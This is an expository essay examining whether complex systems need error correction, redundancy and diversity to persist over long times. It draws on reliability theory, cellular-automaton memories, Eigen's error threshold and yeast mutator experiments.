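# Do complex systems need error correction, redundancy and diversity to last for very long times?

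## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Computers, species and governments all have many interacting parts, and parts fail all the time. Work in engineering, ecology and systems theory has led to the general claim that such systems can last for very long times only if they correct errors, keep spare parts or copies, contain variety, and repair the material they run on. "Very long" here means anything from a few thousand years, where written records provide some of the evidence, to millions of years, where the evidence comes mostly from fossils, genes and mathematics.

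The claim has several sources. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann treated error as an essential part of how a machine works and asked how unreliable parts could give reliable results. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), linked his own law on how varied a regulator's responses must be to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished a system's steadiness from its capacity to absorb shocks and carry on.

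None of them showed that every complex, lasting system must have all four features, and it is easy to slide from a modest version of the claim to a strong one. In *Survival of the Systems*, Lenton, Kohler and colleagues credit the ecologist Hutchinson with a modest version, that systems with self-correcting mechanisms tend to persist longer. *Adaptability of systems*, a course page from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, gives a strong version, that sexual reproduction, which produces variation, is necessary for a species to survive hundreds or thousands of generations. Hardly anyone disputes that these features often help, but whether a system can last without them is a separate and much harder question.

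### What has to stay the same

A system persists if it stays within a stated range of form or function, even if its material turns over completely. The range must be stated because it can change whether a system counts as persisting. Salcedo-Sanz, Casillas-Pérez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Persistence in Complex Systems* that persistence has no standard definition, and they show why this matters using two years of hourly visibility readings from a foggy Spanish highway. They counted "fog" whenever visibility fell below a threshold. When they moved the threshold from tens of metres to nearly two kilometres, the same readings gave a completely different record of when fog began and ended.

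How long a longer-lived thing lasts also depends on what must survive. If the parchment must survive, a poem written on it lasts until the parchment burns. If the wording must survive, the poem can last as long as copyists keep copying it, though a single wrong word ends it unless the definition of survival allows for errors. If only the story must survive, translations count, and the poem may outlast its original language.

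A species could mean a particular set of gene sequences, a body form that a fossil hunter would give one name, or an unbroken line of descent. Hardly any species would last even a few generations if it had to keep the same gene sequences, while every living species, counted as a line of descent, is as old as life itself, which *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) dates to about 3.5 billion years ago.

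The age of a state is even harder to determine, because it depends on what counts as the same state. France is a few decades old if its constitution must stay the same, and more than a thousand years old if a succession of governments over roughly the same heartland is enough. Poland disappeared from the map in 1795 and came back in 1918. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, defines survival as remaining in a given condition and adds that non-survival must be permanent. On that definition, either the Polish state died and a new one began, or something other than the state persisted, such as a nation. Writers on the long-term future also speak of lock-in, a condition of the world in which some values or institutions stay in force for a very long time, though the people and machines that uphold them may change.

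Lenton and colleagues use the word identity for whatever a system must maintain to count as the same system, and measure its lifetime from the creation of that identity to its loss. Their definition doesn't say which identity to choose. Ashby's textbook chapter *The Black Box* points out that nobody can repeat the same experiment, only perform another that differs in ways people have agreed to neglect. Similarly, to test whether a system has persisted, people have to agree on which differences are negligible before they look at the outcome.

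Holling's best-known case shows that whether a system persists can depend on how persistence is defined. The spruce budworm is an insect whose outbreaks kill mature fir trees. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch, which gain ground during an outbreak because the insect harms them less. This forest keeps failing if persistence means steady numbers, but it persists if persistence means keeping the same species in the same relationships. Holling argues that it persists because of the outbreaks.

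*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes static from dynamic persistence. A mineral formed deep in the Earth can persist statically at the surface because the reactions that would transform it face a high energy barrier. A hurricane persists dynamically, as a process that continues while air streams through it. *Patterns that persist* (Tzelios and Bishop, 2021) similarly describes organisms as patterns that outlast the constant fluctuation of their microscopic states. The distinction does not depend on the larger proposal by Wong and colleagues, a new law of nature about evolving systems, which *Selection for Function in Complex Distributed Pathological Systems* notes is still debated. Here, passive durability means lasting because physical change is slow, with no detection or repair.

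### The argument in five steps

A condition is necessary for persistence if a system without it cannot last for the stated time, or is vanishingly unlikely to. A sufficient condition guarantees persistence, and a helpful one only makes it more likely. Some authors claim both necessity and sufficiency, as *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) does for five features, but a condition can easily be necessary without being sufficient. Eubanks shows that a system has no chance of lasting forever unless its yearly chance of survival approaches 1, but meeting this condition does not guarantee that it will last. If the yearly chances are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* years is 1/(*n*+1), which approaches 0 as *n* grows.

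The case for necessity, put as strongly as it can be, goes like this:

1. Every physical system suffers faults at some rate.
2. Faults accumulate unless something removes them.
3. Removing them takes spare information or spare parts.
4. Spares fail together unless they differ.
5. The spares and the correctors are physical too, and need maintenance.

So complex systems that last need error correction, redundancy, diversity and maintenance.

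Error correction means detecting departures from a reference state and reversing them. The computer scientist Gács (1986) states that computers need it because information stored anywhere during a computation decays unless the machine actively maintains it. Even with correction, a system can no longer keep its inherited or stored information if the error rate exceeds a limit called the error threshold.

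Redundancy means having more parts, copies or symbols than the system needs when nothing fails. Intuitively, error correction needs redundancy, because a repairer must have some record of the undamaged state to restore it. In engineering, an error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after losing part of it (McCourt, 2023, *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*).

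Diversity means differences among parts or copies that make them respond differently to the same shock. It is part of the argument because spares protect best when their failures are independent, meaning that losing one copy does not make losing another more likely. In a common-cause failure, which some engineers call a common-mode failure, one event or flaw disables several copies at once. Eubanks gives the everyday example of three backups of the same data, all kept in one place.

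The substrate is the physical material and supporting infrastructure on which a pattern or process runs. Maintenance means repairing or replacing the substrate, as distinct from correcting the information it carries. For example, a library whose texts contain no errors may still need its roof repaired.

The conclusion follows only if every step holds without exception, and some steps look weaker than others. Faults might accumulate so slowly in a durable object that it reaches the end of the stated time before they matter. Identical spares also do not always fail together. Two identical hard drives in different cities will not burn in the same fire, though they may share a manufacturing defect. Eubanks counts separation in space as one of several ways to make copies independent, so diversity may be needed only against shocks that reach every copy.

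### How small the risk has to be

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a system that has lasted so far will end. At a constant 1% per century, a system has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand. Its chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, is 0.99^10,000, which is about 2 in 10^44. For an even chance of lasting that long, the hazard rate has to be about 0.007% per century, some 140 times lower.

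When the hazard *h* changes over time, the chance of surviving to time *T* is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

*Cell lineage statistics with incomplete population trees* (2023) applies the same expression to dividing cells, with the death rate summed along each line of descent. The chance of survival depends only on this total, regardless of when the risk comes, and is better than 50% if the total stays below about 0.69.

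A constant hazard seems a fair first guess for species. The biologist Leigh Van Valen plotted survivorship curves for more than 25,000 taxa (groups such as genera and families) on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that the risk of extinction does not depend on age. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) reports that the lines for extinct groups were almost straight, so an old group was about as likely to die out as a young one. It also mentions an exception, the arvicolids (voles and lemmings), whose record does not fit a model of random extinction.

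A system is much more likely to last if its hazard falls over time. If the hazard starts at 1% per century and halves every thousand years, the cumulative hazard over a million years is about 0.15, and the chance of lasting that long is about 86%. But every source of risk has to decline. If even one stays fixed at 1% per century, the chance is 2 in 10^44 or less, however well the system deals with the others.

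The difference between "helpful" and "necessary" is also a matter of degree, and it depends on the length of time, so a claim of necessity is incomplete unless it names one. A system with a hazard of 0.007% per century has about a 50% chance of lasting a million years. If removing a feature doubles the hazard, that chance drops to about 25%, and the feature was helpful. If removing it raises the hazard to 1%, the system has almost no chance of lasting a million years, and the feature was necessary for all practical purposes. Yet even without that feature, the system would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

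### Why survivors are poor witnesses

To find out what complex systems need to last, researchers must compare systems that survived with systems that vanished. If every old system they studied had redundancy, that alone would prove little, because the vanished systems may have had it too.

Investors call this mistake survivorship bias, which *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) defines as analysing only the cases that survived a selection process. Elton, Gruber and Blake found in 1996 that it inflated the measured returns of mutual funds by 1.4% a year, because failed funds had dropped out of the data. Carhart found in 1997 that correcting for it removed most of the apparent persistence in fund performance.

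Biologists have worked out how strong the effect can be. *The time-dependent reconstructed evolutionary process with a key-role for mass-extinction events* (2013) treats the case where species arise and die out at the same rate. For example, if a group starts with one species, and the rates of splitting and extinction are both 10% per million years, the expected number of species after 100 million years is still one. But only about 1 in 11 such groups has any living species by then, and those that do have 11 on average. The surviving groups look successful, but in the model only luck separates them from the groups that died out.

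The family trees of survivors also show a burst of early branching, the "push of the past", which *Exact and efficient phylodynamic simulation from arbitrarily large populations* (2024) attributes to survivorship bias. Researchers can add to the bias by choosing the largest groups to study. *Trees of Unusual Size* (2012) warns that such groups tend to show rapid early diversification even when the rates never changed. This matters a good deal for claims about diversity, because a group that happened to last and grow will usually be diverse, whether or not diversity kept it alive. Life on Earth as a whole is a single case, and if it had died out, nobody would be here to study it.

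*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) also notes that a feature many species inherited from one ancestor may be ancient and useful without being essential. Page gives more weight to features that arise independently in separate lineages. Independent origins are better evidence because they suggest that the problem tends to lead to that solution, but a feature that was very helpful but not essential would also arise repeatedly.

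### Two tests of necessity

One test is to remove error correction, redundancy or diversity from some systems and compare them with otherwise identical systems that keep it. If only the systems without the feature fail, the feature helps such systems last. A theorem can also prove that nothing in a model lasts without the feature, but it must then be established whether real systems satisfy the model's assumptions.

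Removal experiments can mislead, though. In *Robustness and complexity*, the biologist Steven Frank (2023) argues that once a system corrects its components' errors, the pressure on those components to perform well declines, and they may become less reliable. Similarly, an office that buys a spelling checker might stop hiring people who can spell. Its letters would then fill with mistakes if the checker were taken away, even though offices wrote good letters before spelling checkers existed. A removal experiment can therefore show that a system with its present parts depends on its corrector, but not whether a system that had never had one, and had kept sturdier parts, would have lasted. Experiments are also short, so a collapse within weeks is stronger evidence than a small rise in hazard that must be extrapolated over a million years.

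The other test is to look for a long-lived system that lacks the feature. One sound counterexample defeats a universal claim, however many other survivors have the feature. A sound counterexample is hard to establish because the system must actually lack the feature, not just appear to, and must have lasted long enough. With a 1% risk of failure per century, more than a third of systems would reach ten thousand years by luck, so a survivor of that age is very weak evidence about what it takes to last a million years. A system that had lasted a million years without the feature would be much stronger evidence, because luck would essentially never produce a survivor of that age at the same risk.

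Defenders of the claim can always escape a counterexample by stretching their terms. Granite lasts, for example, but they can say that its chemical bonds "correct errors" when they spring back after a knock, and that its many similar crystals are "redundant copies". Or they can say that neither granite nor anything else that lasts without repair is "complex". Either move makes the claim untestable. Holling's vocabulary carries a similar risk. In one passage Holling describes resilience as a measure of the persistence of systems, which makes "lasting systems need resilience" close to saying that lasting systems last. Elsewhere Holling is more careful and treats resilience as the property and persistence as its result. Page faces the same problem, observes that people can redescribe almost any behaviour in terms they favour, and asks for evidence that the supposed ingredients can vary independently.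 It is fair to ask for the same evidence here. For the claim to be testable, error correction has to involve both detection and reversal, which excludes passive durability, and "complex" has to mean having many interacting parts whose arrangement matters, whether or not anything repairs them.

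## Error correction in memory and computation

The simplest way to correct errors is to keep three copies of something and use the version that most of them agree on. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

Spare copies do little on their own over long periods, however. Suppose a single bit (a 0 or a 1) has a 1% chance each year of flipping to the opposite value. Von Neumann worked out how such a memory decays. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the chance that the bit is right after *s* steps is

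½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s,

which gets closer and closer to a coin toss. After 100 years, a lone bit is right 57% of the time. A vote among three copies that nobody has touched for a century is right 60% of the time, which is hardly better. But if someone compares the three copies every year and rewrites any copy that disagrees with the other two, the bit is right 97% of the time after a century. The number of copies is the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the yearly correction.

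Tripling everything is also an expensive form of protection. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a theorem about sending messages through a noisy channel, and it applies equally to storing a message and reading it later. Every channel has a capacity, measured in message bits per symbol sent. Below capacity, a sender who encodes the message in long enough blocks can make the chance of error as small as they like. Above capacity, no code can do this. If noise flips each bit with probability *p*, the capacity is

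C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For *p* = 1%, the capacity is about 0.92 bits per symbol, so a long message needs about 9% more symbols than it has bits. Sending a 1,000-bit message three times takes 200% more symbols, and about one message in four still contains an error after a majority vote on each bit.

Shannon's theorem shows that redundancy makes it possible to send long messages almost perfectly over a noisy channel. It also shows that some redundancy is necessary, because any noise reduces the channel's capacity below 1. The theorem assumes, though, that the devices that encode and decode the message never fail.

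Codes can work with this little redundancy because one spare symbol can protect many others. A single extra bit that records whether a hundred bits contain an odd or even number of 1s can restore any one of them if the reader knows which one is missing. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Defect tolerance* that nothing like this works for physical parts, because a broken transistor needs a working transistor of the same type to replace it. They show that when every part is of a different type, no scheme beats duplicating each one. Sharing spares reduces the number needed only when some parts are of the same type.

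### Circuits made of faulty gates

The device that counts the votes can fail too. In von Neumann's model, the whole machine is built from gates, which take in a few bits and put out one. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others.

Take a gate that outputs the majority of its three inputs. If these should all be the same, and each is wrong with probability η independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

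ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Von Neumann applied this formula repeatedly, as if the signal went through successive rounds of voting. When ε is below 1/6, the error settles somewhat above ε. For example, if gates fail 8% of the time, it settles at about 10%. When ε is 1/6 or more, the error approaches 1/2 however small it was at the start, and the signal disappears. Genes have a comparable limit, the error threshold, which depends on the mutation rate.

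Voting can preserve a bit, but a circuit also has to compute with it. A gate that combines different bits may go wrong whenever any one of its inputs is wrong. If the gate itself fails with probability ε and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, its output error can be as high as ε + 3η. Von Neumann's construction builds every stage in triplicate and adds voting gates, and it keeps errors under control only if ε is below 0.0073. He did not regard this limit as fundamental, and Hajek and Weller later raised it to 1/6 by pairing the majority gate with a different computing gate, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024).

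The proof that three-input gates can tolerate an error rate of at most 1/6 covers only formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds just one other gate. For circuits in general, the best proven upper limit for gates with *k* inputs is 1/2 − 1/(2√k), or about 0.21 for three inputs. Shutty, Wootters and Hayden list both results in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2020) and know of no gates for which the true limits for formulas and general circuits differ.

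Evans and Schulman gave the argument for the general limit on noise, and *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) develops it step by step. A noisy gate passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information in its inputs. A gate with *k* inputs can gather information from *k* places, so the losses and gains balance when k(1 − 2ε)² = 1. With more noise than that, information about a large number of inputs cannot reach the output, however the circuit is wired.

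Reliability of this kind can require a huge number of components. In von Neumann's first construction, every extra layer of gates roughly triples the size of the circuit, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 gates. A second construction, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit. After each computing step, a restoring stage takes majority votes among wires from different parts of the bundle, which reduces the share carrying the wrong bit. Von Neumann estimated that with gates that fail once in 200 operations, a computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. With a quarter more wires in each bundle, or 17,500, it would run about 1,600 times as long, or nearly a year and a half.

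For some tasks, any circuit built from noisy gates needs extra gates to be reliable. Dobrushin and Ortyukov announced a proof of this in 1977, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) found two questionable steps in it and gave a new proof in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*. Their example is the parity function, which tells whether the number of 1s among *n* input bits is odd. A circuit of perfect gates can compute it with about *n* gates, but a circuit of noisy gates needs at least on the order of *n* log *n*.

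Parity depends on every input, so misreading just one reverses the answer. If a circuit misreads each of 100 bits with a probability of 1%, its answer is wrong 43% of the time. To keep the answer reliable as the number of inputs, *n*, grows, the chance of misreading each bit has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Pippenger and colleagues treat part of each gate's noise as noise on its incoming wires. If each wire fails with probability δ and a bit travels over *m* wires, all *m* fail with probability δ^m. Reducing this to about 1/*n* takes a number of wires proportional to log *n* for each bit, so carrying all *n* bits takes a number proportional to *n* log *n*.

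This theorem proves necessity under specific assumptions. Each gate fails independently with the same fixed probability, and a failed gate outputs the opposite of the right value. The designer has a finite set of gate types, which limits how many inputs a gate can have. The circuit must reach the required reliability on every possible input, and that reliability can be any probability above one half.

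Even under these assumptions, parity is a bad case. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had shown separately that a logarithmic factor is enough for every function. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, proved that "almost all" functions, in a certain technical sense, need only a constant factor more gates with noise than without. The logarithm also grows slowly. If δ is 1%, the argument requires roughly three wires per bit for a million bits and six for a trillion.

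### Memory without a central controller

Unlike a circuit that computes an answer once, a memory has to hold its contents indefinitely. In a large memory, errors appear everywhere at once, and a single repairer that visits the cells one by one may take so long that most of them decay before it finishes a round. Gács concluded in 1986 that reliable computation with unreliable components must use massive parallelism, with many parts working at the same time. This raises the question of whether cells can correct one another without a controller.

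Mathematicians study error correction in memory using cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells. Each cell repeatedly updates its state based on its current state and those of its neighbours. To store one bit, they set every cell to 0 or every cell to 1. Noise then changes cells at random, and the memory works if most cells still hold the original value much later.

Majority voting doesn't reliably correct errors when cells are arranged in a line. Suppose every cell should be 0 and noise has created an island of ten 1s. If each cell takes the majority of itself and its two neighbours, the 1 at each end of the island stays 1 because one of its neighbours is also 1, so the island doesn't shrink. Noise moves the two ends back and forth at random, and the average time until they meet is infinite. Meanwhile, more islands appear. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács,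 2023) reports that Lawrence Gray proved the same failure for all rules on a line in which cells have two states, are affected only by their nearest neighbours, and never switch to 0 because there are more 1s around them.

On a plane, a vote among a cell and its four neighbours isn't good enough either. Each corner cell of a square island has two neighbours in the island, so with its own vote the island has a majority of three out of five. Noise that favours neither value eventually wears the island away, but if the noise even slightly favours the island's value, a large island grows.

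Toom's rule changes only which cells vote. Each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Suppose an island of 1s among 0s is enclosed in a right triangle whose long side faces northeast. The cells along that side have 0s to the north and east, so they switch to 0. No cell outside the triangle switches to 1, because at most one of its three votes comes from inside. The triangle therefore loses a layer at every step, whatever the island's shape. Weak noise slows this shrinking but cannot stop it, even if all the noise favours the wrong value. Toom proved that under such weak noise, the memory lasts forever on an infinite grid.

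The reference state in this scheme is the value that most of the grid holds. No cell stores a master copy or has the information to determine whether it is inside an island. Error correction therefore doesn't need a supervisor or a protected original, which matters for any system too large or scattered to have either.

Toom's proof allows some correlation between faults, as long as the chance of faults at every one of *k* given places and times is at most ε^k. It doesn't cover disasters that disable many cells at once. If ε is 1%, the chance that 100 particular cells all fail in the same step must be no more than 10^−200. A power cut that disables them once in a million years would far exceed that limit.

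Gács and John Reif extended Toom's rule from storing a bit to carrying out any computation. Their design repeats each symbol over a plane of cells and applies Toom's rule within each plane. For a computation that uses *S* cells for *T* steps, the number of copies of each symbol grows only as the square of log(*ST*).

Specialists conjectured that every noisy one-dimensional automaton loses its information. Gács refuted this with an automaton that groups its cells into colonies. Each colony simulates one cell of another error-correcting automaton, whose cells also form colonies, and so on without end. The lower levels repair small errors, and the higher levels repair damage too large for the lower levels.

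The design is very complicated, and Gács notes that nobody has found a much simpler example. Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024), in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, simulated part of a simplified version by Gray, in which each cell has 2^293 possible states. They left out the hierarchy of simulated automata and found that the basic layer could still recover after noise destroyed half the cells at each of 500 steps, but not when it destroyed 60%. Experts had seen simple rules fail on a line and wrongly concluded that every rule would, which is a reason for caution about claims that something is necessary.

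### Why finite memories fail in the end

Toom's rule can keep a bit forever only on an infinite grid. On a finite grid, if noise can change any cell to any state, there is always some chance that it will change enough cells at once to erase the bit. With 100 cells, each with an independent 1% chance of being forced to the wrong value, the chance of losing the bit in a single step is at least 10^−200. This minimum never falls, so the bit is certain to be lost given unlimited time.

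The condition that every change must be possible is essential. In a model that Gács describes, a healthy cell can catch a disease only from a sick neighbour, so a population with no sick cells, however small, stays healthy forever.

A finite memory can still last a very long time. In *Squeezing codes* (2025), Lake and Ro expect the lifetime of a good memory on an *L* × *L* grid to grow roughly as

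(p_c/p)^(αL),

where *p* is the noise level, p_c is the highest level at which the memory works, and α is a positive constant. Their simulations agree with this. The exponent contains the side length *L* instead of the number of cells because a strip of wrong cells that stretches right across the grid can be enough to reverse the memory. If α were 1 and the noise were a tenth of the limit, going from a 20 × 20 grid to a 40 × 40 grid would make the memory last 10^20 times as long. Estimates that digital storage could last for billions of years rely on similarly steep gains from redundancy.

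If the grid keeps growing, failure may no longer be certain. Suppose the hazard falls exponentially with the grid's side length, and the side length grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the grid's age, with a large enough constant. The total hazard over all future time is then finite, so the memory has a nonzero chance of lasting forever, provided that somebody can keep adding cells without introducing new risks. For a fixed period such as a million years, a large enough grid of fixed size is enough.

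### New memory rules and the need for a clock

For a long time, Toom's rule was almost the only known simple memory of this kind, but work since 2025 suggests that it is not a lucky exception. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) proved that majority voting on a plane works for any group of voters within a cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood, as long as rotating the group by half a turn changes it. Toom's three voters meet this condition, but the group made up of a cell and its four neighbours does not.

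They also trained small neural networks to find rules that erase large islands of errors. Out of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories, none of which used majority voting. One of these rules works only when there is noise. Without noise, small islands of errors can stay on the grid indefinitely, but a moderate amount of noise that favours the other value breaks them up. Faults can therefore sometimes help a system persist.

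Lake and Ro's squeezing codes correct errors in another way. In the version they call R, 0s spread to the north and south while 1s spread to the east and west. Islands of 0s therefore grow taller and narrower, and islands of 1s grow wider and flatter, until they vanish. The correction can make an island larger at first.

The proofs by Toom, by Pajouheshgar and colleagues, and by Lake and Ro all assume that every cell updates at the same moment, which requires a shared clock that never fails. Such a clock is a hidden central controller, which real systems often lack. In Lake and Ro's simulations, R tolerates a noise level of about 15% with a clock and about 3% when cells update at random times. Another of their rules, T, loses its memory without a clock even when there is no noise. But all 37 of the trained rules kept working without a clock in simulations, and Pajouheshgar and colleagues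 modified some of them so that they worked only without one.

Simulations cover limited sizes and times, so proofs are stronger evidence for claims about very long periods. Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule works without a clock, but his method did not cover squeezing codes, where the same surroundings can push a cell either way. *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) gives the first proof that R also works without a clock. It divides space and time into large blocks and shows that, from one block to the next, random updates clear errors at least as well as a suitable clocked rule would, apart from rare exceptions. Toom's theorem then guarantees that the memory survives if the noise is weak enough. The paper also introduces a rule that is stable in both two and three dimensions, whereas R fails in three. A shared clock is therefore not a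 general requirement for memory, though it helps some memories and others can't work without one.

### How far the theorems support premises 1 to 3

The theorems establish premises 2 and 3 for exact information under constant, roughly independent noise, and for little else. They assume premise 1, that every physical system suffers faults at some rate, and most also assume that the rate stays the same. Von Neumann called this second assumption unrealistic, since a component's chance of failing may depend on its inputs, its history and its environment.

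Premise 2, that faults accumulate unless something removes them, follows from von Neumann's decay formula when the fault rate is constant. But a bit with a one in a billion chance of flipping each year, perhaps because a high energy barrier holds it in place, has a 99.9% chance of being correct after a million years without any correction. A record of a million such bits would then contain about a thousand errors, and whether it needs correction depends on how many errors its readers can tolerate.

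Premise 3, that removing faults takes spare information or spare parts, has the strongest mathematical support, because Shannon's theorem and the parity bound show that some redundancy is unavoidable. But these results apply to messages and answers that have to be exactly right, and many lasting things don't need to be exact. For example, a stone wall can still keep sheep in after every stone has lost a chip.

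The parity bound also depends on how faults occur. Suppose all the gates in a parity circuit fail together 1% of the time and work perfectly otherwise. The smallest circuit, with no redundancy, is then right at least 99% of the time, however many inputs it has. Adding gates that fail at the same moments would not make it more reliable.

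## Error correction in living lineages

Every generation copies its genes with some errors, like a message sent repeatedly through one of Shannon's noisy channels. But parents can leave more offspring than the population needs, so some copies can be wrong as long as enough of the others are right. Computer memories usually lack this advantage.

### How long a genome can be

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how many copying errors a lineage can absorb in this way. Suppose a genome has *L* sites, and copying gets each one wrong with probability *u*, independently of the others. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − u)^L. If an individual with the correct sequence leaves *s* offspring, on average s(1 − u)^L of them are also correct, so the sequence lasts only if

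s(1 − u)^L > 1.

Taking logarithms shows that *L* must stay below ln(s)/[−ln(1 − u)], which is very close to ln(s)/u when *u* is small.

If each sequence leaves two offspring and the error rate is 1%, the limit on sequence length is about 69 sites. Brandenburg simulated this case in *Nonlinear aspects of astrobiological research* (2007), starting with 1,000 copies. Sequences of 70 sites died out after about 1,800 generations and sequences of 71 sites after about 400, while slightly shorter ones kept multiplying. With an error rate of 10^−8, the limit rises to about 70 million sites.

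The longest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of *s*, so extra offspring increase it much less than more accurate copying does. Raising *s* from 2 to 1,000 makes it about ten times longer, and cutting the error rate to a tenth has the same effect.

In this calculation, selection removes errors without any mechanism that finds and repairs them. Faulty copies die or fall behind, and correct ones take their place. Selection still needs redundancy in the form of surplus offspring, since the limit is zero sites when *s* is 1. Selection counts as error correction if the reference state is "a genome that works", because it detects departures when their carriers die or breed less and reverses them when the offspring of others fill the gap. It doesn't count if the reference is one particular sequence, because it lets through any change that does no harm.

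Eigen's limit also creates a puzzle about how life began. The first molecules that copied themselves probably made many errors and had no way to correct them, so they could hardly have carried instructions for anything more complex, including a corrector. One proposed answer is the hypercycle, in which several short molecules, each below the limit, carry parts of the information and help one another multiply. In a simulation that Brandenburg describes, a parasitic molecule that took help without giving any eventually destroyed the whole cycle. Other simulations avoided this by spreading the molecules over space, which let them move into parasite-free areas faster than the parasite grew. Even if hypercycles are the wrong answer, something must have copied itself for a while without a corrector, which Eigen's limit allows only for short genomes.

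### Losing the best genotype without dying out

The meaning of the limit depends on what *s* stands for. Brandenburg's simulation treats every faulty copy as dead, so *s* is the total number of offspring, and a population beyond the limit goes extinct. In Eigen's own model, faulty copies survive and compete, so *s* is how many times faster the best sequence reproduces than the rest, and beyond the limit the rest replace it.

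Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, call the point where the best genotype disappears the error threshold and the point where the population disappears the extinction threshold. In one example from their two-genotype model, genotype A leaves three offspring and genotype B leaves two, but mutation affects A's offspring at twice the rate of B's. A's mutant offspring are B, and B's mutant offspring die. When mutation affects 25% of B's offspring and 50% of A's, each genotype leaves 1.5 faithful copies of itself. At higher rates B outbreeds A and A vanishes, but the population survives until mutation affects 50% of B's offspring, beyond which B can no longer replace itself.

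Between those two rates, the lineage survives but loses its original genotype. Its new genotype performs less well but is harder for mutation to damage, an outcome biologists call "survival of the flattest". The extinction threshold is the threshold relevant to whether a lineage can last at all.

The error threshold is also less general than Eigen's formula suggests. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) cites a proof by Wagner and Krall that the threshold exists only if no mutation is lethal. When some mutations are lethal, the worst mutants die and stop competing, so a few individuals with the best genotype always remain. Bull and colleagues' model has a threshold despite including lethal mutations, because its two genotypes lose different shares of their offspring to mutation. The models without a threshold assume equal mutation rates. They also guarantee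 that the best genotype persists only in an infinite population whose size never falls. In a real population, chance can remove the few individuals that carry it, and the whole population can die out.

### Yeast without its correctors

Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that no experiment had demonstrated an error threshold. Herr, Ogawa and colleagues reported one in baker's yeast in *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* (2011), but in Bull and colleagues' terms it is an extinction threshold, because whole colonies failed to grow.

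Yeast has two main ways to correct copying errors. DNA polymerase δ, an enzyme that copies DNA, proofreads as it goes, cutting out wrong letters. Mismatch repair then replaces letters that still don't pair properly. Herr and colleagues estimated that each system catches more than 99% of the errors that reach it, so together they reduce errors more than 10,000-fold.

The team made 21 variants of *POL3*, the gene for the polymerase, each with a change in the proofreading part. They put the variants into yeast cells with a single set of genes, some with the mismatch repair gene *MSH6* and some without it. The cells also carried an intact *POL3* on a separate loop of DNA, which kept them alive until the test began. The team then added a chemical that kills cells carrying this loop.

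All the variants formed colonies when only proofreading was damaged. When *MSH6* was also missing, four formed no visible colonies, including *pol3-01*, which cannot proofread. Those four had raised the mutation rate 25- to 50-fold even with *MSH6* present, whereas variants that raised it two- to eightfold survived the loss of *MSH6*.

The team measured mutation rates by counting cells that became resistant to the poison canavanine, which happens when a mutation disables the gene *CAN1*. Colonies grew normally at up to 5 × 10^−5 such mutations per division, and many grew more slowly above that. The most error-prone strain that still grew had a rate of about 10^−3 and was very sickly. The four combinations that failed had calculated rates of 2 to 4 × 10^−3. Yeast therefore tolerated mutation rates 1,000 times the normal level but collapsed above about 10^−3 inactivating mutations per gene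 per division. To check this limit, the team deleted *MSH2* instead of *MSH6*, which disables more of the repair system and raises the mutation rate another two- to threefold. Strains that had been close to the limit then failed too.

This result agrees well with Eigen's formula. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so a rate of 10^−3 disables about six of them per division, and on average one of the six is a gene the cell needs to survive. A dividing cell leaves two cells, so *s* is 2, and the formula's limit is an average of ln 2, or about 0.7, lethal errors per copy of the genome.

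In a larger screen, Herr and colleagues collected 113 independent mutants that grew despite starting with *pol3-01* and no *MSH6*. In 39 of them, a second change in the polymerase had made copying more accurate. The weakest of these changes cut the mutation rate threefold, and the strongest brought it back to normal in cells that still had mismatch repair. The team inferred that the other 74 mutants probably had changes elsewhere in the genome that improved accuracy, but did not find the genes.

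None of the 39 had regained proofreading. Their altered polymerases probably either inserted the right letter more often or detached after a mistake, so that another enzyme could remove it. The yeast therefore needed an error rate below the threshold, but not these two correctors in particular. This supports Frank's worry about removal experiments. Normal yeast depends on its correctors partly because its polymerase has evolved alongside them, and a single mutation was enough to make the polymerase more accurate.

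A second set of genes also helps. Yeast cells with two copies of each gene can still divide when their mutation rate is 10,000 times normal, because many errors do little harm if the other copy of the gene works.

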